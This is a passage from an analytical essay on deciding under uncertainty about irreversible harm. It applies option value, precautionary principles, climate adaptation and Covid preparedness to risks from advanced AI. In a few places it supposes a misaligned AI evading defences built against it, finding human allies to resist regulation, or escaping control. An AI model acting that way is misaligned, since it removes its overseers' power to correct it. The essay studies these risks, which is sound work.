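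In these models, more uncertainty always means more delay, because adopting a policy to cut emissions commits society to its whole future cost, whereas postponing it for a month adds only a month's emissions. Pindyck concedes that treating all of a policy's costs as sunk may be extreme. For advanced AI, the comparison could easily go the other way, since a company can end a pause after a month, but another month of development might produce a system that nobody can switch off.

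That assumes people would end the pause. Laws create agencies, budgets and companies that profit from the rules, which all make repeal harder. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, counts both political inflexibility and sunk costs as economic irreversibility, and reports that in environmental policy this is often larger than the irreversibility of the damage.

To add this risk to the first example, suppose a pause becomes permanent with probability s even if research shows the technology to be safe. Waiting is then worth 9 × (1 − s), and it is the better choice only if L is above 100 + 90s. If s is one half, the cut-off is 145. If s is 1, the cut-off is 190, the same as when waiting teaches nothing, because nobody will act on the results.

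Narayanan and Kapoor warn that limits on the spread of AI would need ever harsher enforcement, which is partly a claim that s is high. The case for a pause is stronger if it has a fixed end date, though the research may not be finished by then. Similarly, Pindyck reports Kolstad's finding that, in climate policy, temporary emissions cuts are better than permanent ones.

Advice to "wait" is ambiguous because both supporters and opponents of regulation can describe their policy as keeping options open. An article in Lawfare argues that when AI creates a meaningful risk of catastrophe, governments should regulate it rather than wait until they can measure the costs and benefits. An opponent might say that the government should wait before passing a law. Which delay has option value depends on whether regulating or not regulating would be harder to reverse, and on whether anyone will learn anything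 in the meantime.

### Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned option value into a rule for regulators. The usual precautionary principle holds, roughly, that uncertainty about a harm doesn't excuse failing to act against it. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes a narrower Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the price as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information arrives.

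In the first example, the premium is the 10 that people give up by not using the technology in the first period. A developer accepts a similar premium by keeping a model's weights private for six months while testers examine the model, because outside researchers lose six months of work with it. The developer can still publish the weights afterwards, but could not have recalled them once they were published. If someone steals the weights in the third month, the developer loses the option that the delay was meant to preserve.

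Sunstein's rule is more demanding than a general appeal to caution because it weighs what is given up to keep an option open against the value of keeping it open. It supports a pause that comes with a research programme much more strongly than one during which nobody studies anything.

Sunstein's 2006 article has a separate Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. The two principles can apply separately, since the loss of one rare orchid species is irreversible but far from catastrophic, while a severe financial crash can be catastrophic but largely reversible. A terminal harm from AI would fall under both. Some defences against it would make sense even if we were going to learn nothing new.

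### When the probability has no agreed basis

The rule p × L > 10 needs a value for p. If L is 1,000, waiting is right when the chance of harm is above 1 per cent, and published estimates for an AI catastrophe fall both above and below that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates have no sound basis. Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* considers what regulators can do in that situation. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein doubts that anyone has grounds for choosing between 10 and 60 per cent as the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years.

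Regulators can sometimes decide without a precise figure. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and would bring benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worthwhile at every point in that range. Similarly, if L were 1,000 and everyone in the AI dispute agreed that p lay between 2 and 30 per cent, they could all support waiting. If the agreed range were 0.1 to 10 per cent, this method would give no answer.

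Another approach, maximin, ignores probabilities and selects the option whose worst case is least bad. Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which a person chooses between two options. The first leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and the second to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who didn't know the odds would take the second. Gardiner, following John Rawls, limits maximin to cases where there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about the gains they give up. The threat must also be credible.

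Without those limits, maximin leads to absurd choices. In the first example, the worst result is 0 for waiting and 10 − L for deploying, so maximin favours waiting whenever L is above 10. At L = 11, this means waiting, worth 9, instead of deploying, worth 17.9, to avoid a possible loss of 1. Sunstein also imagines a society that spends so heavily on removing every conceivable catastrophe that it could easily have nothing left for harms that are merely terrible but 90 per cent likely. This resembles Wildavsky's worry about limitless nightmares.

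Sunstein therefore makes the case for maximin depend on how much worse one worst case is than the other, and on how much people lose by avoiding it. Extinction meets the first test more clearly than any other harm. The second test is harder to meet, because Sunstein thinks that removing every worst case from AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A temporary pause gives up much less than a ban, so it comes closer to meeting Gardiner's condition about gains. But if a pause delays a cure by a year, the patients who die in that year are also a permanent loss.

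Maximin also doesn't favour either option when a rival may go ahead anyway. If another company might build the dangerous system, extinction is the worst case whether or not the first company waits. To choose, the first company has to ask how much waiting would change the chance of disaster, which requires some judgement about probabilities after all.

### When the loss has no limit

People who worry about extinction often count all the future lives it would prevent, and that number has no obvious upper limit. If L is infinite, p × L is above 10 for any p greater than zero, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe would be enough to forbid deployment and, by the same reasoning, many other things.

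The comparison breaks down because waiting also has some tiny chance of extinction, for instance from an engineered disease that AI might have helped to stop. Both choices then have an expected value of minus infinity, so comparing expected values cannot rank them, even if one is a million times more likely to end in disaster. Infinite benefits cause the same problem. Acemoglu and Lensman must assume that the discount rate is higher than the new technology's growth rate, because otherwise the value of its future output would be infinite.

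The usual solution is to assume that value has an upper limit. Acemoglu and Lensman mention a 2023 model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. Whether people should use it depends crucially on how averse they are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much they can benefit from extra consumption. If there is, faster growth eventually adds little to the lives of people who are already rich, while extinction would still take everything they have.

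A limit makes the sum possible again, but the answer can then depend heavily on where someone sets it. If L is at most 1,000, a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand should deploy the technology in the first example. If L is a million, the same person should wait until the chance falls below one in a hundred thousand. Experiments on AI systems could narrow the range of credible probabilities, but they cannot settle how bad the loss of the whole future would be.

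## Climate change: adaptation and its limits

The economists who developed option value had forests and farmland in mind. Governments have since faced the same kind of choice about the atmosphere, because much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays there for centuries. People everywhere have had to adapt to the resulting warming, and they have done so long enough to show what a society can do about a harm after it arrives and which losses it cannot repair.

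### Reactive and planned adaptation

The IPCC's 2001 glossary distinguishes reactive from anticipatory adaptation, and also planned from autonomous adaptation. Adaptation is planned when it results from a deliberate policy decision, made because people know that conditions have changed or soon will. It is autonomous when it happens without such a decision, such as when people respond to prices. If a drought makes feed expensive and a herder sells half the cattle, the adaptation is reactive and autonomous. If a government builds storm shelters after a deadly cyclone, it is reactive and planned.

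The shelters also prepare people for the next cyclone. Much planned adaptation both responds to past harm and prepares for future harm, because climate hazards recur. The same coast floods again, perhaps a little higher, and people can use what they learned from the last flood.

### Why governments find adaptation easier

Adaptation is usually easier to agree on than mitigation because the people who pay for it get most of the benefit, and get it soon. If a town raises its levee, its residents are safer by next spring, whereas the benefits of cutting its emissions are shared with everyone on Earth and mostly come decades later.

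Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country suffers 2 per cent of the world's climate damage and has $1 billion to spend. Sea walls would prevent $3 billion of damage at home. Emissions cuts would prevent $10 billion of damage worldwide, but only $0.2 billion of it at home. The country builds the walls, although the cuts would prevent more than three times as much damage. If fifty such countries all cut their emissions, each would avoid $10 billion of damage for its $1 billion. But each would avoid even more damage by building walls while the other forty-nine cut emissions, so an agreement to cut emissions is hard to reach and keep.

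Some mitigation brings quick, local benefits. The World Health Organization estimates that making fossil fuel prices reflect the harm to people's health could save 1.2 million lives a year through cleaner air, according to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). Most of the people saved would live in the countries that raised their prices. Adaptation loses its political advantage when one country pays and another benefits, as when a European government finances a sea wall in Mozambique that protects hardly any of its own voters.

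### What adaptation has achieved

*A systematic global stocktake of evidence on human adaptation to climate change* (2021), by Berrang-Ford, Siders and colleagues, reviewed research on what people had done to adapt. A network of 126 researchers, helped by machine learning, screened more than 48,000 articles and kept 1,682 that documented adaptation in practice. Most of the adaptations were fragmented, local and incremental. The researchers found limited evidence of transformational change (for example, moving a town rather than raising its houses) and "negligible evidence" that adaptation had reduced risk.

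This lack of evidence doesn't prove that adaptation fails. To show that a new crop or a sea wall reduced risk, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, which is difficult and expensive. The review also covers only academic publications, so it would miss a farmer who started sowing two weeks earlier unless a researcher had recorded the change. Still, people who rely on adaptation need to measure its results to know which responses are worth repeating.

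A heatwave in August 2003 killed about 15,000 people in France, many of them elderly. The government responded with a heat warning system and a national plan, which included checks on frail people living alone and cooled rooms in care homes. When another long heatwave came in July 2006, it caused about 2,000 extra deaths. French epidemiologists calculated from the temperatures and earlier death records that it would have caused about 6,400 if people had been as vulnerable as before. Milder weather can't explain the difference because the calculation accounted for temperature, but some of the reduction may be due to people's memory of 2003 rather than the government's plan.

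Bangladesh took much longer to adapt. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what was then East Pakistan. After independence, the government and the Red Crescent trained volunteers to spread warnings, but there were too few shelters, and a cyclone in 1991 killed about 140,000 people. The country then built many more shelters. When Cyclone Sidr, a very strong storm, hit in 2007, it killed several thousand people. Differences between the storms are unlikely to explain a fall that large. Bangladesh was able to make these changes over 37 years because it survived both earlier disasters.

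### The money

IISD, a sustainable development research institute, reports that 172 of 197 countries had a national adaptation plan, strategy or policy in 2025, although 36 countries' plans were out of date. These figures come from the *Adaptation Gap Report*, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes each year to compare what countries need to adapt with what they get.

The 2026 edition, titled *Ready? Not* according to allAfrica (2026), came out on 4 November. UNEP estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. In 2024 they received between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in public money from developed countries, about a tenth of that need and about $1 billion more than in 2023.

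Governments agreed in 2025 to try to triple this finance by 2035. Global Issues reports that doing so would provide $85 billion to $120 billion a year, only 20 to 29 per cent of the inflation-adjusted need. These percentages match a need of $420 billion, the 2035 figure in Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026), which is probably the same $305 billion in future prices. The estimate excludes private companies' own needs, which could double it. The total depends on what counts as adaptation, but even a considerably lower estimate would leave a shortfall.

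Help after a disaster can be smaller still. Nepal asked the UN's "loss and damage" fund for $20 million after floods in August 2026. According to Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026), that would cover 0.7 per cent of the nearly $3 billion cost.

### Soft and hard limits

More money would help with soft limits to adaptation, such as when a village knows how to build a sea wall but can't pay for one. *Global Evidence of Constraints and Limits to Human Adaptation* (Thomas, Theokritoff et al., 2021) reviewed 1,682 studies and found that the most common obstacles to adaptation worldwide were a lack of finance and weak governance and policy.

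At a hard limit, no amount of spending on adaptation can prevent the harm. In its 2022 assessment, the IPCC judged that some warm-water coral reefs, coastal wetlands, rainforests, and polar and mountain ecosystems had already reached hard limits. It also warned that above 1.5°C of warming, small islands and regions that depend on melting snow and glaciers could reach hard limits in their supply of fresh water.

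How soon people reach a limit depends on how much the planet warms. *Adaptation does not keep pace with increasing climate impacts*, a commentary from the London School of Economics, concludes that adaptation will remain feasible only with deep cuts in emissions. Adaptation and mitigation are therefore poorer substitutes for each other than in the invented budget above. If every country builds sea walls instead of cutting emissions, the sea will eventually rise higher than the walls can hold back.

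### Losses that people cannot reverse

Some parts of the climate system have tipping points, levels of stress beyond which a change sustains itself. The change may then continue even if the stress stops growing, and reversing it may require much cooler conditions than those that triggered it. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025), which had 160 contributors from 23 countries, describes the state of these systems.

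When the sea stays too warm, corals expel the algae that feed them, turn white, and die if the heat lasts. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025) conclude in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point, with warming now at about 1.4°C. They put the threshold between 1°C and 1.5°C, with a central estimate of 1.2°C. They stress that not everything is lost, because crossing the threshold speeds up the decline of reefs rather than killing them all suddenly. But they expect no working reefs "at meaningful scale" unless warming settles below 1.2°C after as small an overshoot as possible.

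The world had already passed 1.2°C of warming when the first edition of the report appeared in 2023. McField and colleagues explain that they did not yet realise how close the upper end of the range was. In 2024 average warming exceeded 1.5°C, and the worst bleaching on record was under way. So detection, the D in the timing condition, took at least two years in one of the most closely monitored ecosystems. Ocean warming also lags behind the build-up of greenhouse gases, so past emissions will do more damage than is visible now.

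Measured losses of living coral have been less alarming so far. The Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network's *Marine heatwaves are closing the window for coral reef recovery* (2026) draws on 21.1 million observations from 36,886 reef sites. It reports that average hard coral cover fell from 30.2 per cent in 1980–2009 to 27.3 per cent in 2020–2024, a loss of about a tenth.

Reefs used to have decades to recover between major bleaching events and are now lucky to get five or six years, according to Manuel González Rivero, the report's lead author. The four global bleaching events since 1998 each removed between 6.5 and 9.9 per cent of the coral cover, or about 8 per cent on average. After losing 8 per cent, reefs have to grow by 8.7 per cent to recover, but in the years after the third event they grew by only about 6 per cent. At those rates, each round of bleaching and recovery leaves about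 2.5 per cent less coral than the one before.

Forecast losses are much worse than those to date. ABC News' *Almost all coral reef ecosystems face risk of collapse in 50 years* (2026) reports that the International Union for Conservation of Nature judged in October 2026 that 96 per cent of shallow reef systems were critically endangered and could disappear by 2075. Local measures such as less fishing and cleaner water can help reefs withstand heat, and people can replace some of what reefs provide, for instance by building breakwaters. But neither would bring back a reef that had already turned to rubble and algae if the sea was still too warm for coral.

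Ice sheets change far more slowly, but their decline also reinforces itself. As the Greenland sheet melts, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster. Much of the West Antarctic sheet rests on ground below sea level that slopes down inland, so as the sheet's edge retreats, it exposes thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster. Lenton and colleagues have high confidence that both sheets have tipping points, probably around 1.5°C of warming, beyond which several metres of sea-level rise become irreversible.

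Sea level rise would take centuries or longer, so people on most coasts would have time to build sea walls and move inland. In a rich country the loss would be permanent but survivable. Some island states would have no inland areas to move to and could become uninhabitable. Their citizens could live elsewhere, but no later policy could restore the islands.

Adaptation cannot help a species that is already extinct. The Bramble Cay melomys, a small rodent, lived only on one low island in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea. Rising seas and storm surges destroyed much of its vegetation. People last saw the animal in 2009, and biologists who searched the island thoroughly in 2014 found none. A captive colony could have saved the species, but only if someone had started it while there were still animals to catch. Nearly 44 per cent of reef-building coral species now face an elevated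 risk of extinction.

### Overshoot

Governments now expect warming to pass 1.5°C and hope to bring it back down. UNEP's October 2026 emissions assessment, as summarised by Carbon Brief (2026), calls exceeding that level "imminent and unavoidable". In its most favourable scenario, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then falls. This would require cutting global emissions by 45 per cent by 2035, but countries' current pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent.

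Whether lowering the temperature after an overshoot would help depends on how fast each system responds. According to Lenton and colleagues, fast systems are vulnerable to even a short overshoot, so the peak temperature matters most for them. Slow systems can tolerate a temporary overshoot, so they depend on how long it lasts and where the temperature settles. Even the most favourable scenario would take reefs well past the top of the estimated range for their threshold. It might still spare the ice sheets if people brought the temperature down soon enough.

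They also warn that most of these systems would add to global warming if they tipped, making it harder to bring the temperature down. They call acting in advance "the only credible risk management strategy" for tipping points. They are scientists who also advocate faster emissions cuts, and some of their thresholds are very uncertain, including the one for the collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's main circulation. But uncertainty about where a threshold lies doesn't justify waiting for the damage, because people may recognise that they have passed it only afterwards.

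### What carries over to AI

Climate change mostly does its damage gradually and leaves governments in place. After a heatwave or a cyclone, officials can count the dead and change their plans, as they did in France and Bangladesh. A capable misaligned AI, unlike the sea, might also look for ways around the defences built against it. The successes of climate adaptation are therefore a fair guide to AI harms that recur and affect only some people at a time, such as fraud or attacks on hospitals' computers, but we can learn little from them about a harm that removes the officials or their power over the system that caused it.

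The irreversible losses are more informative about AI because they have happened under favourable conditions. People have had decades of warning, temperature is easy to measure, and governments remain in control, yet adaptation still cannot restore a dead reef or a lost species. For a loss of control of AI, the warning might be shorter and the measurements would be worse.

The 1.5°C limit resembles a warning level. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to try not to exceed it, but they set no response that had to start as warming approached it. The world is going past the limit even though governments can measure warming. If an AI company or government publishes a capability threshold without deciding on a response and rehearsing it, AI systems could pass that threshold in the same way. Governments responded much faster to the thinning of the ozone layer, so the climate record suggests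 that a slow response to AI is possible but not certain.

Slowing AI development has much the same political problem as mitigation. A company that pauses bears the cost and shares the benefit with the whole world, while a company that trains its staff to recognise fraudulent emails keeps most of the benefit. Defences against everyday AI harms are therefore likely to get more effort than preventing a loss of control, whatever the relative risks. However, if Christiano's estimates are even roughly right, many of the people who would make sacrifices for caution now would benefit from it within a few years, which is rarely true of emissions cuts.

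Gradual disempowerment is more like the decline of the reefs than like a cyclone, because each loss is partly repairable but leaves less capacity to repair the next. González Rivero worries more about the steady erosion of the conditions reefs need to recover than about the coral already lost. To watch for the same thing in AI, a government would have to count incidents and also check each year whether its officials could still understand, overrule and replace the systems they rely on.

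## Pandemics: response after the outbreak and preparation before it

Governments have had decades to respond to climate change, but in early 2020 they had only weeks to respond to Covid-19. They closed schools and borders and paid millions of people to stay at home, on a scale few people had thought possible. Vaccination, the most successful part of the response, relied on research that scientists had begun long before the virus appeared.

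### The warnings

Covid-19 was the third dangerous coronavirus disease to emerge in twenty years. SARS spread from China to more than two dozen countries in 2002 and 2003 and killed nearly 800 people before health workers contained it. MERS, first identified in 2012, kills about a third of diagnosed patients. In October 2019, Johns Hopkins University ran an exercise in which officials and executives managed an imaginary coronavirus pandemic.

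Some places were ready for Covid because they had adapted to smaller outbreaks. After SARS hit Taiwan hard, its government set up a command centre for epidemics. Taiwanese officials began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day Chinese authorities announced the first cluster of cases, and Taiwan recorded only seven Covid deaths in 2020. South Korea handled a MERS outbreak badly in 2015, then changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval. It had a Covid test in use by early February 2020.

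Experience could also mislead. People with SARS are infectious mainly when they are visibly ill, so isolating the sick was enough to stop it, but people with Covid can spread the virus before they have symptoms. The United Kingdom had written its plans for influenza, and its official Covid inquiry concluded in 2024 that it had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Wildavsky objected to specific preparation because of this risk. In October 2019, an international panel of experts ranked the United States and the United Kingdom as the two best-prepared countries in the world, but both went on to have far more Covid deaths per capita than Taiwan or South Korea.

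### The lost weeks

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency, its highest formal alarm, on 30 January 2020. The declaration did not oblige governments to take any particular action. In the United States, the first official test kits were faulty, and regulators did not let other laboratories use their own tests until the end of February. The British government announced a lockdown on 23 March, 53 days after WHO's declaration.

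Delay was harmful because infections grew exponentially. If they double every three days, 1,000 infections become about 5,000 in a week and 25,000 in two. The British inquiry reported in 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, nearly half of that wave's total. That figure comes from a model, and lockdowns did harm of their own, but few epidemiologists doubt that earlier action would have saved many lives. In the timing condition, D was short because scientists knew about the virus within days. Most of the lost time was in R, because governments still had to decide what to do once the alarm was raised.

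### Vaccines in eleven months

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on about 10 January 2020. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days and injected the first volunteer in mid-March. British regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months after the genome was published. The previous record for a vaccine against a new target was about four years, for mumps.

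Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Injected mRNA provoked harmful inflammation until Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed in 2005 that altering one of its building blocks largely prevented this. Other researchers, studying SARS and MERS, had learned that the best target was the spike protein, which these viruses use to enter cells. By 2017 they had found two small changes that hold the spike in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. Vaccine designers could apply the same changes to the new virus almost at once. Oxford University's vaccine used a different method, which its developers had already tried against MERS.

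COVID-19 vaccines arrived quickly partly because of a good response after the outbreak. The US government spent more than $10 billion on vaccines and treatments, and paid factories to make doses before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked. But money cannot always replace earlier knowledge. In 1984, the US health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years, and there is still no approved one. The coronavirus was a much easier target, which nobody could have guaranteed beforehand.

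The preparation that helped most was general. Nobody developed mRNA technology for Covid, and it would have been just as useful against a different virus with a suitable target. This supports Wildavsky's preference for broad knowledge over plans for one particular danger, although someone had to fund the research years before it was needed.

### The toll

Countries reported 7.0 million Covid deaths from 2020 to 2023. WHO's *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026) estimates 22.1 million more deaths than past trends predicted, about 0.3 per cent of the world's population. The larger figure includes unrecorded Covid deaths and deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals. The estimate is uncertain because, according to WHO, only a third of countries have high-quality mortality data.

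The worst year of the COVID-19 pandemic was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths, although vaccines were already available. WHO attributes the peak to deadlier variants such as Delta and to severe strain on health systems. Many people in poor countries also had no access to a vaccine that year. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in its first year, but it came too late for millions of other people.

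The world economy shrank by about 3 per cent in 2020, and in January 2022 the International Monetary Fund projected a total output loss of $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that adequate preparation for pandemics would cost the world about $31 billion a year. If a pandemic as costly as Covid comes once in fifty years, the average loss is $276 billion a year. Preparation then pays for itself if it reduces that loss by more than about 11 per cent, without counting the lives saved.

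### Why preparation lapses

Most of the money for stopping SARS disappeared after the disease did. By 2016 a team in Houston had manufactured a trial batch of SARS vaccine but could not find funding to test it in people. The US government distributed about 85 million masks from its stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. A company has little reason to develop a vaccine for a disease that nobody currently has, and a health minister who buys masks may leave office long before anyone needs them.

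Elections may make this worse. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending on natural disasters with votes in more than 3,000 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They distinguished relief, which is spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, which is spending beforehand, for example on flood control. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so that a county's usual politics or a popular president would not distort the result.

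Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The government's spending matched these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, about a sixteenth as much.

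Yet preparedness was the better investment. Healy and Malhotra found that counties that had received more preparedness spending later suffered less damage, and calculated that $1 of it prevented about $7 of damage over the next four-year election cycle. The benefit then shrinks by about a third each cycle, because defences wear out and money today is worth more than money later. The total over all cycles is about $15. They acknowledge that this is an average, and that the next dollar would probably prevent less damage if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects.

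They tested several explanations. Voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, and preparedness mostly takes the form of public goods such as levees. Relief two years before an election counted about as much as relief just before it, so voters were not simply forgetting earlier spending. Even after Hurricane Katrina, concern about flood protection faded quickly. In late 2006, the year after the hurricane, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed slightly, but that hardly explains such a large fall.

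### Do voters really dislike prevention?

Later work supports the electoral result outside the United States. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans significantly reduced the cost of disasters to town budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for the plans.

This can happen even when voters are fully rational. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model such voters, who know that politicians spend too little on prevention but cannot see a politician's motives. These voters re-elect the underspenders and would punish anyone who spent more. For example, a voter who suspects that a new levee is mainly a favour to a contractor has reason to distrust the politician who proposes it.

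Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that the public does want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 more in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent would put relief first. Most people in the more sceptical groups, such as Trump voters, also favoured prevention. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

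Survey respondents can favour prevention without paying for it, so Gilens and colleagues looked at real state referendums on disaster preparedness. Voters had approved 9 of 11 (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of similar referendums on all subjects. The sample is small, and some of the votes took place soon after a disaster.

The two findings are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Every survey respondent learns about the governor's spending, but in a real election few people know that anyone strengthened a levee. Healy and Malhotra report tentative evidence for this. In the late 1990s the federal programme Project Impact gave selected communities grants for preparation and involved local residents and businesses in the work. Relative to the previous election, the president's party did about two points better there than in other counties, though Healy and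 Malhotra could not rule out that other differences between the places explained the gap.

Information may do more than experience of disaster to build support for preparation. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021), a survey of 2,618 Americans, found that people who had lived through disasters were no more willing to pay for preparation than people who had not. Telling respondents how much damage an investment would prevent, and how little it would cost, raised support. Visible benefits may help too. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez) studied a Mexico City programme that helped households withstand water shortages and gave people a benefit they could notice before a crisis.

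This is mildly encouraging for AI. A government that prepares for loss of control would pay for inspectors and security, which voters will rarely see. But these studies suggest that public indifference can change, and that politicians who explain what they are preparing for may lose less support than they fear.

### What governments agreed after Covid

WHO member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It is legally binding, according to WHO, but only for countries that ratify it, and they cannot yet do so. Negotiators left the hardest part, the sharing of pathogens, for an annex, and the agreement will not open for signature until governments adopt that annex.

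Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Poorer countries, which had to wait for Covid vaccines, want guarantees before they hand over samples. In a pandemic, the agreement would have participating manufacturers make about a fifth of their output available to WHO, with at least half of that share free.

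Governments missed their May 2026 target for finishing the annex. In September they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover, what a country must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. The same month, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported that one of the accord's architects was worried about the delay. After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. If governments meet it, they will have agreed on rules for sharing pathogens more than seven years after the first Covid cases, and ratification will take longer.

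The United States will probably not take part. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had been among WHO's largest funders, and member states approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than WHO first proposed. In August 2025, the US health department also cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Governments set up a separate Pandemic Fund in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare. It began with about $2 billion, although WHO and the World Bank had estimated that these countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year.

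### Covid as a test for a gradual AI transition

As Christiano conceded, a gradual transition to advanced AI helps only if people use the time it gives them. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (May 2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna uses Covid to ask whether they would. She adopts Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That would be extremely fast by historical standards, but slow enough for governments to react.

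Krakovna expected a slow AI takeoff to offer three advantages, and argued that Covid had offered them too. The first was the chance to learn from less advanced AI. Institutions could have learned from SARS in the same way, but most failed to adapt its lessons to a virus that spreads without symptoms. The second was the chance to act on warning signs. Western governments had at least a month's notice of Covid, but mostly did not use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. The third was the chance to reach a timely consensus. Many people were still calling the virus "just like the flu" in March 2020, so anyone who acted in time had to act before most people agreed, and risked looking hysterical.

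Krakovna thought AI could be harder to handle than a pandemic, because its dangers are less tangible than those of a virus. People might dismiss each new system as not really intelligent until a very dangerous one arrived. She concluded that, without better institutions, a slow transition might be little safer than a fast one.

An alignment researcher raised several objections in the discussion that followed. The first was that Covid had brought many new problems, such as a mask shortage so widespread that countries could not simply buy from places the disease had not reached. The researcher argued that the causes of misalignment would probably stay much the same as systems grew more powerful, so they could be studied in advance. Others answered that many Covid failures involved simple problems that experts had understood for years. The researcher accepted this point, which considerably weakens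 the objection.

The second objection concerned time. Most institutions had begun to act within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March. That was too slow for a virus whose cases double in days, but it would be quick enough for an AI transition that lasts years. However, if Christiano is right that AI could now pass through the stages useful for experiments in a few months, a two-month delay would use up much of the available time.

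Another participant thought the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff more than a slow one, because the virus appeared suddenly while the effects of AI would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna partly agreed. She suggested that the response during 2020 was a better guide to an AI transition lasting months, and readiness before 2020 a better guide to one lasting years. The second comparison is more troubling for people who rely on a slow transition, because governments had almost seventeen years between SARS and Covid and most still lacked masks. Krakovna also doubted that visible effects would create the right kind of alarm, since someone with a helpful household robot might point to it as proof that AI did not want to take over the world.

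The alignment researcher's third objection was that people can hope to avoid building a dangerous AI but cannot stop new diseases from appearing. Krakovna replied that people can make pandemics less likely by reducing contact with wild animals and improving laboratory safety. Prevention still has an advantage with AI, since every advanced system begins with a decision by its developers. Another participant saw a disadvantage in that, unlike a virus, which has no customers or employees to lobby for it, a dangerous AI could easily find human allies to help it resist regulation.

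A later commenter on Krakovna's essay judged governments slightly less harshly, and thought institutions might improve with practice, at least on dangers similar to ones they had already met. Governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, although Britain had delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid "cancelling Christmas", and several countries banned travel to stop Omicron after it was already spreading at home.

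That improvement was possible because people survived to make it. Covid's excess deaths are permanent losses, but the pandemic left governments, laboratories and courts in place, so officials could change their rules between waves, companies could redesign vaccines for new variants, and the British inquiry could establish what had gone wrong. Covid killed well under 1 per cent of the people it infected, and even the countries that responded worst were never close to losing the ability to respond. This weakens an argument that one person raised in the discussion but did not accept, that people had limited the harm from Covid and so would probably limit the harm from AI. South Korea's mistakes over MERS led to 38 deaths, and it had five years to correct them before Covid arrived. After an irreversible loss of control of AI, people would have no such time to correct their mistakes.

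## Dangers that were headed off before serious harm

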